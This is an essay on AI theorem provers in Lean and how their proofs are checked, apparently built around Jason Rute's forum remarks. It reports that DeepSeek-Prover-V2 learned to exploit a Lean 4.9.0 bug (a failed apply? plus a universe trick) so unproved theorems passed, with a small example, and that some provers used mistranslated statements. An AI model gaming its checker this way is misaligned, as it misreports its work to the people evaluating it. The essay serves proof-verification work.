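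Xin did not really dispute this, saying that the result with 128 attempts was already good and that more attempts added little for the compute they used. Xin defended the pooled figure as an approximation to "pass@infinity", the score with unlimited attempts. Rute answered that this score should be close to 100% for any model, which the formula above supports, because a model has some tiny probability of producing almost any proof, and even a biased coin eventually comes up heads.

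Xin's argument about which unit to count was better. Counting attempts favors tree search over models that write whole proofs, because a tree search may use Lean hundreds of times in one attempt. But tree search also needs many model calls to assemble a single proof, so counting calls puts it at a disadvantage. A limit on GPU time avoids both problems, though it still depends on the hardware. Rute did not object to using a variety of models in itself, and expected 128 attempts from each of the paper's 15 models to beat 8,192 attempts from one.

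### Two olympiad problems that were not

The paper also included two proofs of problems from FIMO, a set of formalized problems from IMO shortlists. Within 20 minutes of the announcement, Kim Morrison and Sébastien Gouëzel found that neither proof solved the original problem.

Morrison found the fault in the first problem, which concerns fractions a/b close to √n. The formal statement used `Nat.sqrt`, which rounds down to a whole number, so the root of 10 is 3. The prover could then take a to be the rounded root and b to be 1, which made the statement trivial. The other problem is about a function on positive integers, but the formal version also allowed zero, and setting y = 0 gives the answer almost immediately. Morrison and Gouëzel noticed this in the same minute. Later that day Thomas Zhu, who had not seen their posts, found both faults and worked out how the prover had used them.

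Xin promised to correct the paper and posted five proofs of olympiad problems from miniF2F as replacements. Morrison warned against claiming to have solved an IMO problem based on "a broken problem from a poorly maintained database". Kevin Buzzard was more forgiving and blamed the datasets. Rute, who had not helped find the errors, advised people to talk to someone connected with the IMO before announcing that their AI had solved one of its problems.

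### DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and the tactic that proved anything

On 30 April 2025, Jiang (2025) brought news of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to the forum in the thread *DeepSeek-Prover V2*. The prover had solved 49 of the 657 problems then in PutnamBench, a benchmark of formalized problems from the Putnam, an American undergraduate contest. It had also scored 88.9% on the test half of miniF2F. PutnamBench's maintainer, George Tsoukalas, called 49 a huge improvement and asked DeepSeek for the proofs. Rute called the prover "impressive work". Provers have since solved all of PutnamBench.

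The next morning Wang Jingting, who had tried the smaller of the two models and liked it, reported that both Putnam proofs in the paper's appendix used the tactic `apply?` and otherwise seemed to prove nothing of substance. Rute agreed that the proof looked wrong, since it ignored most of the assumptions. Either the benchmark problem or DeepSeek's checking was faulty, and if the checking was at fault, Rute feared that the scores "might be much too high".

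`apply?` helps people write proofs by searching the library for lemmas that fit the current goal and printing them as suggestions. If none of them finishes the proof, it fills the gap with a hidden `sorry` so the user can carry on without an error message. Lean normally warns when a theorem uses `sorry`. DeepSeek's previous prover had relied on such messages to check whether a proof was complete, and Xin, who had since left the company, believed the new one did the same.

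Forum members began rechecking DeepSeek's published miniF2F proofs. Auguste Poiroux ran them all in Lean 4.9.0, the ten-month-old version DeepSeek had used, and found no problems. Five minutes later, Pietro Monticone pointed out an `apply?` in one proof from the validation half. Poiroux had misread it as another tactic, `exact?`, and the software had printed no warning. The exercise was to show that if n non-negative numbers multiply to 1, their sum is at least n. The model stated the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, which implies this, but gave only `apply?` as proof of the inequality.

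That evening Rute announced that this was probably an AI agent "finding and exploiting a bug in Lean". The usual command for listing the axioms behind a theorem, `#print axioms`, showed nothing suspicious about the proof, so Rute argued that even a diligent team would have missed it. Rute first called this a soundness bug, but Patrick Massot objected that the term means specifically that the kernel accepts a false proof. `#print axioms` is only a convenience, and in Massot's view the main fault was a pipeline that never checked whether the kernel had accepted the proof. Zhu then explained that there were two unrelated bugs. The one in `#print axioms` affected a newer version of Lean than DeepSeek's, and Zhu had found it by chance while debugging. Less than an hour after the announcement, Rute apologized for being "too sensationalist".

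The retraction turned out to be too sweeping. Overnight Zhu reproduced the fault in a fresh copy of Lean 4.9.0 and posted that "I need to take back much of what I said earlier". This is a small example:

```
theorem f : False := by
  have := Type*
  apply?
```

Lean sorts its types into numbered levels called universes, and `Type*` refers to a type without fixing its level. This would normally cause an error, but in Lean 4.9.0 a failed `apply?` suppressed every later warning and error, so Lean left the theorem out without reporting a problem. DeepSeek's Putnam proofs produced the same effect by wrapping ordinary numbers in `Cardinal.toNat`, a function that turns the size of a set into a natural number. The wrapping had no mathematical purpose. Rute had suspected the evening before that this function was connected.

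Rute had also asked why, if `apply?` could solve anything, the model didn't use it everywhere. The example suggests this was because a failed `apply?` still triggered the warning unless the model also used the universe trick. Reinforcement learning rewards any proof the checker accepts, so once the model had found the combination, training could make it more common.

Rute was therefore right that the model had exploited a bug in Lean, but he misidentified the bug. Massot was also right on his central point, because the kernel never accepted the proof. In Lean 4.9.0, `#print axioms` would have exposed the faulty proof by reporting an unknown theorem. But the proof passed an ordinary build. It also passed `lean4checker`, which runs compiled theorems through the kernel again, because the theorem was missing from the compiled file.

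A forum user called GasStationManager then adapted SafeVerify, a stricter checker, to the old version of Lean and ran it on all 439 published miniF2F proofs. SafeVerify rejected the proof already known to be bad. It ran out of memory on one other proof, which passed on a bigger machine. The validation score fell from 222 problems to 221, and the test score did not change.

The Putnam count took longer to settle. Buzzard needed a figure for a talk in Oxford on 6 May, and Rute replied that nobody knew but that it would probably be very close to 49, because the bad examples came from the smaller model. Rute added that a single number was meaningless, since DeepSeek had allowed its large model 1,024 attempts per problem. On 3 June Tsoukalas reported that all 49 proofs had passed SafeVerify, so the `apply?` trick had not inflated the count. However, two of the formal statements had mistakes that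 made them much easier than the real problems, and with those corrected the count was 47.

DeepSeek never answered in the thread. In its revised paper, which Rute noticed in August, DeepSeek acknowledges that the smaller model had used the bug to pass several Putnam problems, and describes the behavior as "noticeably absent" from the large one. GasStationManager doubted this. The bad miniF2F proof had disappeared from DeepSeek's download, and one algebra score in the large model's results table had dropped from 18 out of 18 to 17. These changes are good evidence that the large model had also used the bug at least once.

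### Checking a proof in late 2026

These failures call for different checks. The FIMO proofs were valid but proved the wrong statements, and the `apply?` proofs never passed the kernel's check. Graph2Tac's proofs from a false axiom did pass it, and only checking which axioms they used would have exposed the problem.

The axiom check is the simplest. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three axioms: two statements that imply each other are equal, related elements become equal in a quotient, and one can choose an element from any nonempty type. A `sorry` appears as an extra axiom in the list of axioms a proof uses. But when Wieser (2025) asked for a `leanchecker` option to forbid extra axioms, Zhu pointed out that SafeVerify collected its list with the same unreliable routine as `#print axioms`.

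A proof can also pass this test and the kernel while its statement means something other than what it appears to say. In an example Rute (2025) gave on 7 May, redefining "+" on the natural numbers as multiplication lets Lean prove 1 + 0 = 0 and display it in exactly that form. The remedy is to keep a trusted copy of the statement in a separate file, with `sorry` in place of the proof. According to its page on Reservoir, SafeVerify checks that the submitted file proves the same theorem, replays the proof through the kernel and allows only the three standard axioms.

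Rute wanted the Lean community to support one standard tool of this kind. In *FRO's new verifier*, in October 2025, he asked the developers about their plans. An official tool, `comparator`, now does this job. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends it for any proof that might be "malicious", including AI-generated proofs nobody has reviewed.

All of this assumes a sound kernel, but Lean's kernel was unsound in July 2026. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing odd ones by 3n + 1. The disproof contained no `sorry`, and the kernel accepted it because of a missing check on certain recursively defined types. This was a soundness bug in Massot's sense. Lean's creator explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) that the developers posted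 a fix an hour after receiving a short proof of a contradiction. The disproof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written kernel, because that version had a different bug.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026), who created Isabelle, took the episode as a reason to doubt independent checkers. He knew of no case in which one had caught a soundness error that the main kernel had missed. Two days later de Moura described something close to such a case, in which an AI system at OpenAI had found further mistakes in Lean's kernel and nanoda caught them all. So a second kernel does help if it is up to date.

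Since October, Lean has come with four additional kernels, and a single command, `lake check --paranoid`, checks a project with all of them. One of the kernels, con-leche, has a formal proof of consistency, which Claude wrote under close human supervision. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) cautions that the compiler used to build con-leche could still have bugs. A version in another programming language guards against those.

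The size of the proofs is a newer difficulty. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on which Rute had worked, took about 20 work-years and came to 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had produced in 11 days. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at it, but his computer ran out of memory. He could compile the proof only after the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

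Buzzard tells this story in Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which proposes four questions to ask about such a claim: whether the Lean statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether the code proves the theorem as stated, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel. The third and fourth questions are given here as quoted in Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*. Software can now do most of the checking for the last three, but the first still needs a reader who knows both Lean and the mathematics.

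That reader can have a lot to do. Of the 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October, Buzzard counts about 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. For example, the code for a paper on Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, proves only one of the paper's corollaries.

A Lean proof of the right theorem may still not follow the written argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, report such a mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up. The mismatch doesn't undermine a correctly stated theorem that Lean has checked, but it means the check provides little evidence about the written proof.

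Buzzard's hardest example is the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom has had its AI formalize. Checking the statement alone would mean reading about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. A proof is better evidence here than it would have been for the FIMO problems, where the mistakes made the statements easier, because a classification that left out a group would be false and should have no proof. It would be harder to notice if a definition let in too many groups.

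## Olympiad results, usefulness and the pace of progress

Formal proofs of this size came less than three years after an AI system first did well on olympiad geometry. Rute commented on many of the milestones in between, often within a day, and usually asked how a system worked and who could use it.

### From AlphaGeometry to the gold medals

In January 2024 Google DeepMind announced AlphaGeometry, a program that had solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from past IMOs. The best earlier program had solved 10. Van Doorn (2024) shared the news in *AlphaGeometry* on the Lean Zulip. About an hour later Rute, who had not yet read the paper, said he hoped the team had accounted for data leakage. A model that had seen an old IMO problem could have a badly distorted score.

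Junyan Xu and Kevin Buzzard replied that the training data were synthetic. DeepMind had generated a billion random diagrams, derived every fact it could about each, and worked backwards to find which extra points or lines a proof needed. A language model learned from about 100 million such proofs to suggest useful additions to a diagram, and a rule-based engine did the rest of the proof. That largely answers Rute's worry, though Xu thought old IMO problems might have guided the design of the generator. Heather Macbeth would have put the score at 21 of 32, partly because DeepMind had simplified some problems or counted half a solution as a whole one.

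Five days later Rute turned to the question that seemed most important to them, whether the method would work elsewhere in mathematics. Another area would need a formal way to check solutions and an efficient way to generate millions of solved problems. Its solutions would also have to contain a helpful element absent from the problem statement, such as an added midpoint, that a program could identify and a model could learn to predict. Rute's example was symbolic integration, where that element is the integral itself and can be checked by differentiation. Rute thought many areas might meet these requirements with some work.

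In July 2025 Rute asked whether somebody could verify AlphaGeometry's rules in Lean and translate its proofs. A member replied in the 2025 forum thread *AlphaGeometry doesn't have a secure foundation* that they were already doing this and finding it harder than expected. AlphaGeometry takes the relative positions of points from a numerical drawing, whereas Lean requires a proof of those positions.

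DeepMind's next system, AlphaProof, worked in Lean. In July 2024 it solved three problems from that year's IMO, and a new version of AlphaGeometry solved a fourth. Together they earned 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score, although one problem took three days. In the thread opened by Wieser (2024), *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, Rute congratulated the team and was struck that the main pipeline was the standard one of translating problems into Lean automatically, searching for proofs, and learning from the results. It seemed to Rute that "massive compute and a massive team" could achieve a lot. Rute hoped the result would inspire new ideas and "not just a desire for more massive amounts of compute".

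Rute also wondered what the system did for three days. In October, after watching a talk by DeepMind's David Silver, Rute posted that AlphaProof had generated many variants of the problem, tried to prove or disprove each, and kept learning as it went. Rute concluded that the newer ideas all used language models (to translate problems, create variants and guess answers), while the "workhorse" was still the search and reinforcement learning of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. DeepMind published its paper in November 2025. A passage quoted in Wieser (2025), *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, confirms that a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, supplied hundreds of candidate answers for problems that required finding an answer. Rute did not post in that thread.

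The 2025 olympiad was different because the most prominent results didn't use Lean. That April, van Doorn (2025), in *Proof or Bluff*, had shared a study in which language models averaged under 2 points out of 42 on the USA Mathematical Olympiad. Van Doorn and Buzzard took it as evidence that hard mathematics needs a checker like Lean. Rute remarked only that "pass@n" means very different things for formal proofs and for ordinary answers. In July, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a gold-medal result with proofs in ordinary language. According to *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Harmonic's Aristotle also reached gold that year and ByteDance's Seed Prover reached silver, both with formal proofs.

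In the thread opened by Asher (2025), *OpenAI IMO Gold Medal*, Rute wrote that Lean had been the only way to do well at the IMO a year earlier, which was a huge selling point, but "that is starting to change". Rute also thought OpenAI's training could help Lean, because it apparently worked where no program can check the answer. Several tasks related to formal proof have the same difficulty, such as translating a statement faithfully or breaking a proof into lemmas. Rute and Justin Asher then proposed pausing the discussion for about a week out of respect for the students, because the IMO had asked companies to delay their announcements and OpenAI had not waited. Google made its announcement the next day.

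Rute had already proposed a harder test in Jiang (2025), *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025*, asking whether anybody would read an AI's claimed solution to an open problem if it were in English instead of Lean. Rute thought the AI would have to be right often enough to make reading worthwhile, or else filter out its own wrong answers. Chris Birkbeck would give such a proof about ten minutes, Andy Jiang would read at least the first one, and Martin Dvořák answered "No". In December 2024, Rute had similarly suggested on Bluesky that benchmarks should punish wrong answers severely and treat blank ones as neutral. A medal can't show whether a system is reliable enough to be worth reading, since six problems are far too few to measure how often it is confidently wrong.

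### The Last Mile

In August 2024 a newcomer to the forum asked whether anyone was building an open-source AlphaProof. Rute asked what it would be for and doubted that it would lead to practical tools right away. Albert Jiang agreed, but thought that existing AI could make ordinary Lean users more productive "if the tools are built properly". Kim Morrison, who works on Lean's development, said that there was a huge gap between research demonstrations and usable tools, and that academia gives little credit for the engineering in between.

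Five months later Rute gave Lean users a talk on this, *The Last Mile*. Rute called the talk "intentionally provocative" and admitted to being "one of the worst offenders". By then AI could prove 48% or more of the theorems in test sets from proof-assistant libraries and solve competition problems. Yet ordinary users had little beyond hammers, and their feedback on tools such as Lean Copilot and Tactician had not been positive. Rute claimed the technology was "basically good enough" and that researchers were building the wrong sorts of assistants.

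To show what the right sorts might be, Rute described four imaginary users:

- Alex is a beginner who can't prove that (xy + yz)/y = x + z, and wants suggestions in the editor and perhaps a chatbot.
- Brenda is an expert who can prove ten lemmas before breakfast and wants to be ten times as efficient.
- Catherine runs a long formalization project and wants a server to work overnight, closing simple goals and translating parts of the written plan into Lean.
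- Doug is a research mathematician who wants AI to prove or disprove new conjectures, and is willing to be a guinea pig.

Alex's problem is a good example of what a benchmark would miss. Lean defines division by zero as zero, so the equation is false when y = 0 unless x + z is also zero. Alex needs somebody to point out the missing hypothesis, and a prover that merely fails is no help. (Rute had illustrated the four users with AI-generated pictures, and replaced some of them a few days later after realizing that they reinforced a gender stereotype.)

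Rute preferred that a proof assistant come with a modest, well-documented helper, one far from the state of the art that gives good advice when it works. The other approach is for researchers to release their best model, which is painful to install, heats up the laptop and solves almost nothing in a minute. Users can pay for a hosted model instead of installing one, but the bill can reach $100 on the first day. Rute also put some of the blame on users, for giving up on experimental tools very quickly.

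The criticism of benchmarks went beyond leakage and mistranslated contest problems. In benchmarks drawn from a library, a test theorem often comes right after a very similar training theorem, with the necessary lemmas already worked out and no new definitions. Few benchmarks covered autoformalization or software verification. In the AlphaProof thread, Rute had already urged heavy users, such as Mathlib's maintainers, to write their own benchmarks, because researchers build systems for whatever benchmarks exist.

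Rute's main practical proposal was a central server that would regularly try to fill the `sorry` placeholders in real Lean projects. Different provers would compete, and each success would go back to the project as a proposed change. The server would record how long each prover took and what it cost. This suits Rute's purpose because an unfilled `sorry` in an active project often has no existing formal proof that could leak, and filling it helps someone.

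In the discussion of Rute's talk, Terence Tao called the server the most promising approach in the near term. Alex Kontorovich wanted to try it on a project and asked how. Adam Topaz knew of no easy way yet, but was planning one with Johan Commelin. Kontorovich suggested that users mark the gaps they wanted filled. Morrison objected that nobody would use such markers until AI agents responded to them, and nobody could train the agents without them. Rute preferred to collect every `sorry` first and be selective later.

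The day after the talk, Taelman (2025) proposed in *Incentives & sorry-filling leaderboard* that the idea become an open competition. By May there was a project to create one, which Taelman (2025) presented in *SorryDB project*. The project collects unproved statements from real Lean repositories and aims to test AI systems on them continuously.

### Were the provers good enough?

Rute's argument has a gap because he uses benchmark scores to show that provers were good enough, then explains why such scores are a poor guide to real use. For example, PACT had done much worse than the 48% on theorems added to the library later.

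Hammers are better evidence for Rute's side. Rute noted in the talk that neural provers consistently beat hammers in AI papers, as Graph2Tac had beaten CoqHammer. But hammers were the tools people actually used, so strength can't be the only thing that matters.

The rival explanation is that the models were still too weak for what most users wanted. In an April 2025 lecture, Taelman (2025) listed skepticism about capabilities, technical hurdles and inconvenience as possible reasons why so few mathematicians had adopted neural tools. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, released that month, solved only about 7% of PutnamBench, so it would not have been a partner for Doug however well it was designed.

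Catherine's case got a real test in September 2025, when Math Inc. announced that its agent Gauss had taken about three weeks to formalize a strong version of the prime number theorem, which describes how the primes thin out. People wrote a detailed plan and Gauss turned it into Lean. In the discussion opened by Poiroux (2025), *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion*, Rute asked whether people had broken up lemmas that Gauss couldn't manage. Auguste Poiroux of Math Inc. confirmed that the mathematician's role in adding intermediate steps was "critical".

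Rute also asked about mistakes that are hard to notice. For example, if the plan needs ½ < 1 and the agent states it for natural numbers, Lean rounds ½ down to 0. The theorem is then true and easy to prove, but useless later on. Poiroux said that such mistranslations had happened a few times and that people had to step in. So Catherine could have her overnight server eight months after the talk, but she would have to supervise it closely.

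By 2026 researchers were using general coding agents as provers. *FLARE* (2026), which checks whether two versions of an optimization problem are equivalent, uses Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode to translate the problems into Lean and prove the results. In January 2025 Rute had already advised Lean users to try the Cursor editor with the language model Sonnet 3.5, and researchers to test coding assistants as seriously as specialized provers. Rute had also noted that coding assistants had no access to Lean's goals, an obstacle *FLARE* removes with a connector that lets the agent query Lean as an editor does.

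This supports both explanations. The connector is the kind of unglamorous engineering Rute had asked for, but the models behind it had also become far stronger since Sonnet 3.5, and nobody in these discussions tested an old model with the new tools. Most plausibly, Rute was right about Alex and Brenda, whom a modest, well-integrated helper could have served in January 2025, and too optimistic about Catherine. Doug is harder to place. That same month a mathematician told Rute that ChatGPT had supplied a major insight into a problem, but was reluctant to admit this in a paper for fear of looking less bright, which Rute found sad. So at least one mathematician like Doug was already getting help, though from a chatbot and not from a prover.

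Coding agents also make testing harder. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) points out that a successful Lean build doesn't show that the agent kept the intended statement or avoided using existing solutions. An agent that can search files may find the answer instead of proving the result itself, so the system runs each agent in an isolated workspace.

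### Leanstral

Mistral AI, Rute's employer, released its own agent, Leanstral, in March 2026. The company's *Leanstral* (2026) describes it as built for "realistic repositories", which is close to what Rute had asked for in the talk. Rute's job advert for Mistral's formal mathematics team makes a role in the project likely, but the company's announcement of Leanstral 1.5 that July is signed only "Leanstral Team".

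Mistral reports that Leanstral 1.5 solved 587 of PutnamBench's 672 problems with eight attempts at each. It also gives the number solved at several limits on the length of an attempt, measured in tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads and writes). The last column is calculated from these figures:

| Token limit per attempt | Problems solved | Gain per doubling of the limit |
|---|---|---|
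| 50,000 | 44 | – |
| 200,000 | 244 | 100 |
| 1 million | 493 | 107 |
| 4 million | 587 | 47 |

In the DeepSeek discussion, Rute said that each doubling of varied attempts adds about the same number of proofs. Leanstral's results fit a similar rule for the length of attempts, up to a million tokens. After that the gain halves, perhaps because only the hardest problems remain. The table also shows that a score means little without its budget, since the same model solves 44 or 587 problems depending on the budget.

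Mistral puts the cost at about $4 per problem, compared with $300 or more for ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5, which solved seven fewer problems. The Seed-Prover figure is Mistral's own estimate. Seed-Prover's budget is at most ten days on one GPU per problem, so $300 works out to about $1.25 per GPU-hour. That rate is reasonable, but the average problem may have cost less because it may not have used the full budget.

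Anyone who builds a prover has an interest in choosing such comparisons. Mistral sets aside the higher-ranked provers because they received hints in ordinary language or cost more to run, and it recommends using Leanstral in its own coding tool. Still, the announcement gives the number of attempts, the token limits and the cost, which is more than Rute could get from Harmonic in 2024. Rute's remarks in the discussions above all predate the first Leanstral, so they weren't advertising it, though Rute was building provers throughout.

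Mistral also tested Leanstral 1.5 on FLTEval, the benchmark closest to *The Last Mile*, which is made from real changes to the Lean project on Fermat's Last Theorem. The model scored 28.9% with one attempt and 43.2% with eight. The second score is higher than the 39.6% that Mistral gives for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Leanstral's success on 87% of Putnam problems but under half of these tasks is good evidence for Rute's complaint that competition scores are a poor guide to everyday work.

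Mistral also used Leanstral to look for bugs in 57 software repositories. The agent guessed what the code was meant to do, stated this in Lean and tried to prove it. If that failed, it tried to prove the opposite. It flagged 47 violations, of which 11 were real bugs, five of them new. About three in four alarms were false, but five new bugs are still a useful result in an area where, according to Rute, there were few benchmarks.

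### What Rute said about speed

Rute doesn't give a year or a probability for any milestone in these discussions, and doesn't seem to have made a numerical forecast elsewhere. Other forum members did make forecasts. In June 2025, for example, Jiang predicted that the best general language models would score 8 to 21 points at the coming IMO and that Google's internal system would score at least 30. Google's system solved five of the six problems, for 35 points, so Jiang was right about Google. But OpenAI's result, also from a language model, was well above the range Jiang had given for general models.

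Rute has said more about where the field is heading than about how fast it will get there. In 2019 Rute expected neural networks to overtake hand-made features eventually. The post that accompanied the 2021 notes recommends their ideas on search but gives no timetable. On 23 December 2024 Rute gave a "hot take" that automatic provers needed autoformalization most if they were to solve open problems. Rute's reasoning was that general reasoning models already existed, more were coming, and people would need a way to verify the models' work with certainty.

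That described the later division of labor well. OpenAI's October 2026 release of results with Lean code shows how far autoformalization had come. It also shows why autoformalization mattered, since some of the code did not state the paper's main theorem. But the gold medals of 2025 suggest that "most important need" was too strong. Language models could already find and write correct proofs without autoformalization, which mainly made such proofs easier to trust.

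In most of his other remarks, Rute responds to a particular system, usually with caution. In the Gauss discussion, he counted about 30 definitions, all basic, and saw this as a limit of the method. Math Inc. had contrasted its three weeks with the 18 months a human-led project had spent on the prime number theorem. Rute found the comparison somewhat unfair, because the people on that project were learning Lean as they went and experts had probably formalized other proofs of the theorem faster. He did not think the approach would "currently scale" to Fermat's Last Theorem, joking that one of the company's mathematicians would first have to learn the proof. Buzzard, who leads the human effort to formalize that proof, said he would be "elated" if Math Inc. finished first.

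A year later Anthropic announced its formal proof of that theorem. This doesn't prove Rute's remark wrong, since he had said "currently" and was talking about one company's method, but it shows how soon a fair description of a system's limits could go out of date. Progress on PutnamBench was even faster, from 49 problems solved in April 2025 (47 after corrections) to Leanstral's 587 in July 2026. That is a rise from 7% to 87% in 14 months, and Leanstral was not the strongest prover. Mistral lists Leanstral 1.5 as deprecated from 29 September 2026, less than three months after announcing it.

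Open problems are a better test than Putnam scores because nobody can have trained on the answers. In the AlphaProof thread of July 2024, Will Sawin suggested a list of 573 open problems collected from the work of Paul Erdős, but conceded that this might be premature while AI had not solved the IMO. Groups have since used formal proof search on open Erdős problems. In the same thread, Buzzard imagined a contest to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of primes, and said that "everyone knows this is ridiculous". An AI-assisted proof followed in November 2026. Rute had neither called such a result ridiculous nor predicted it.
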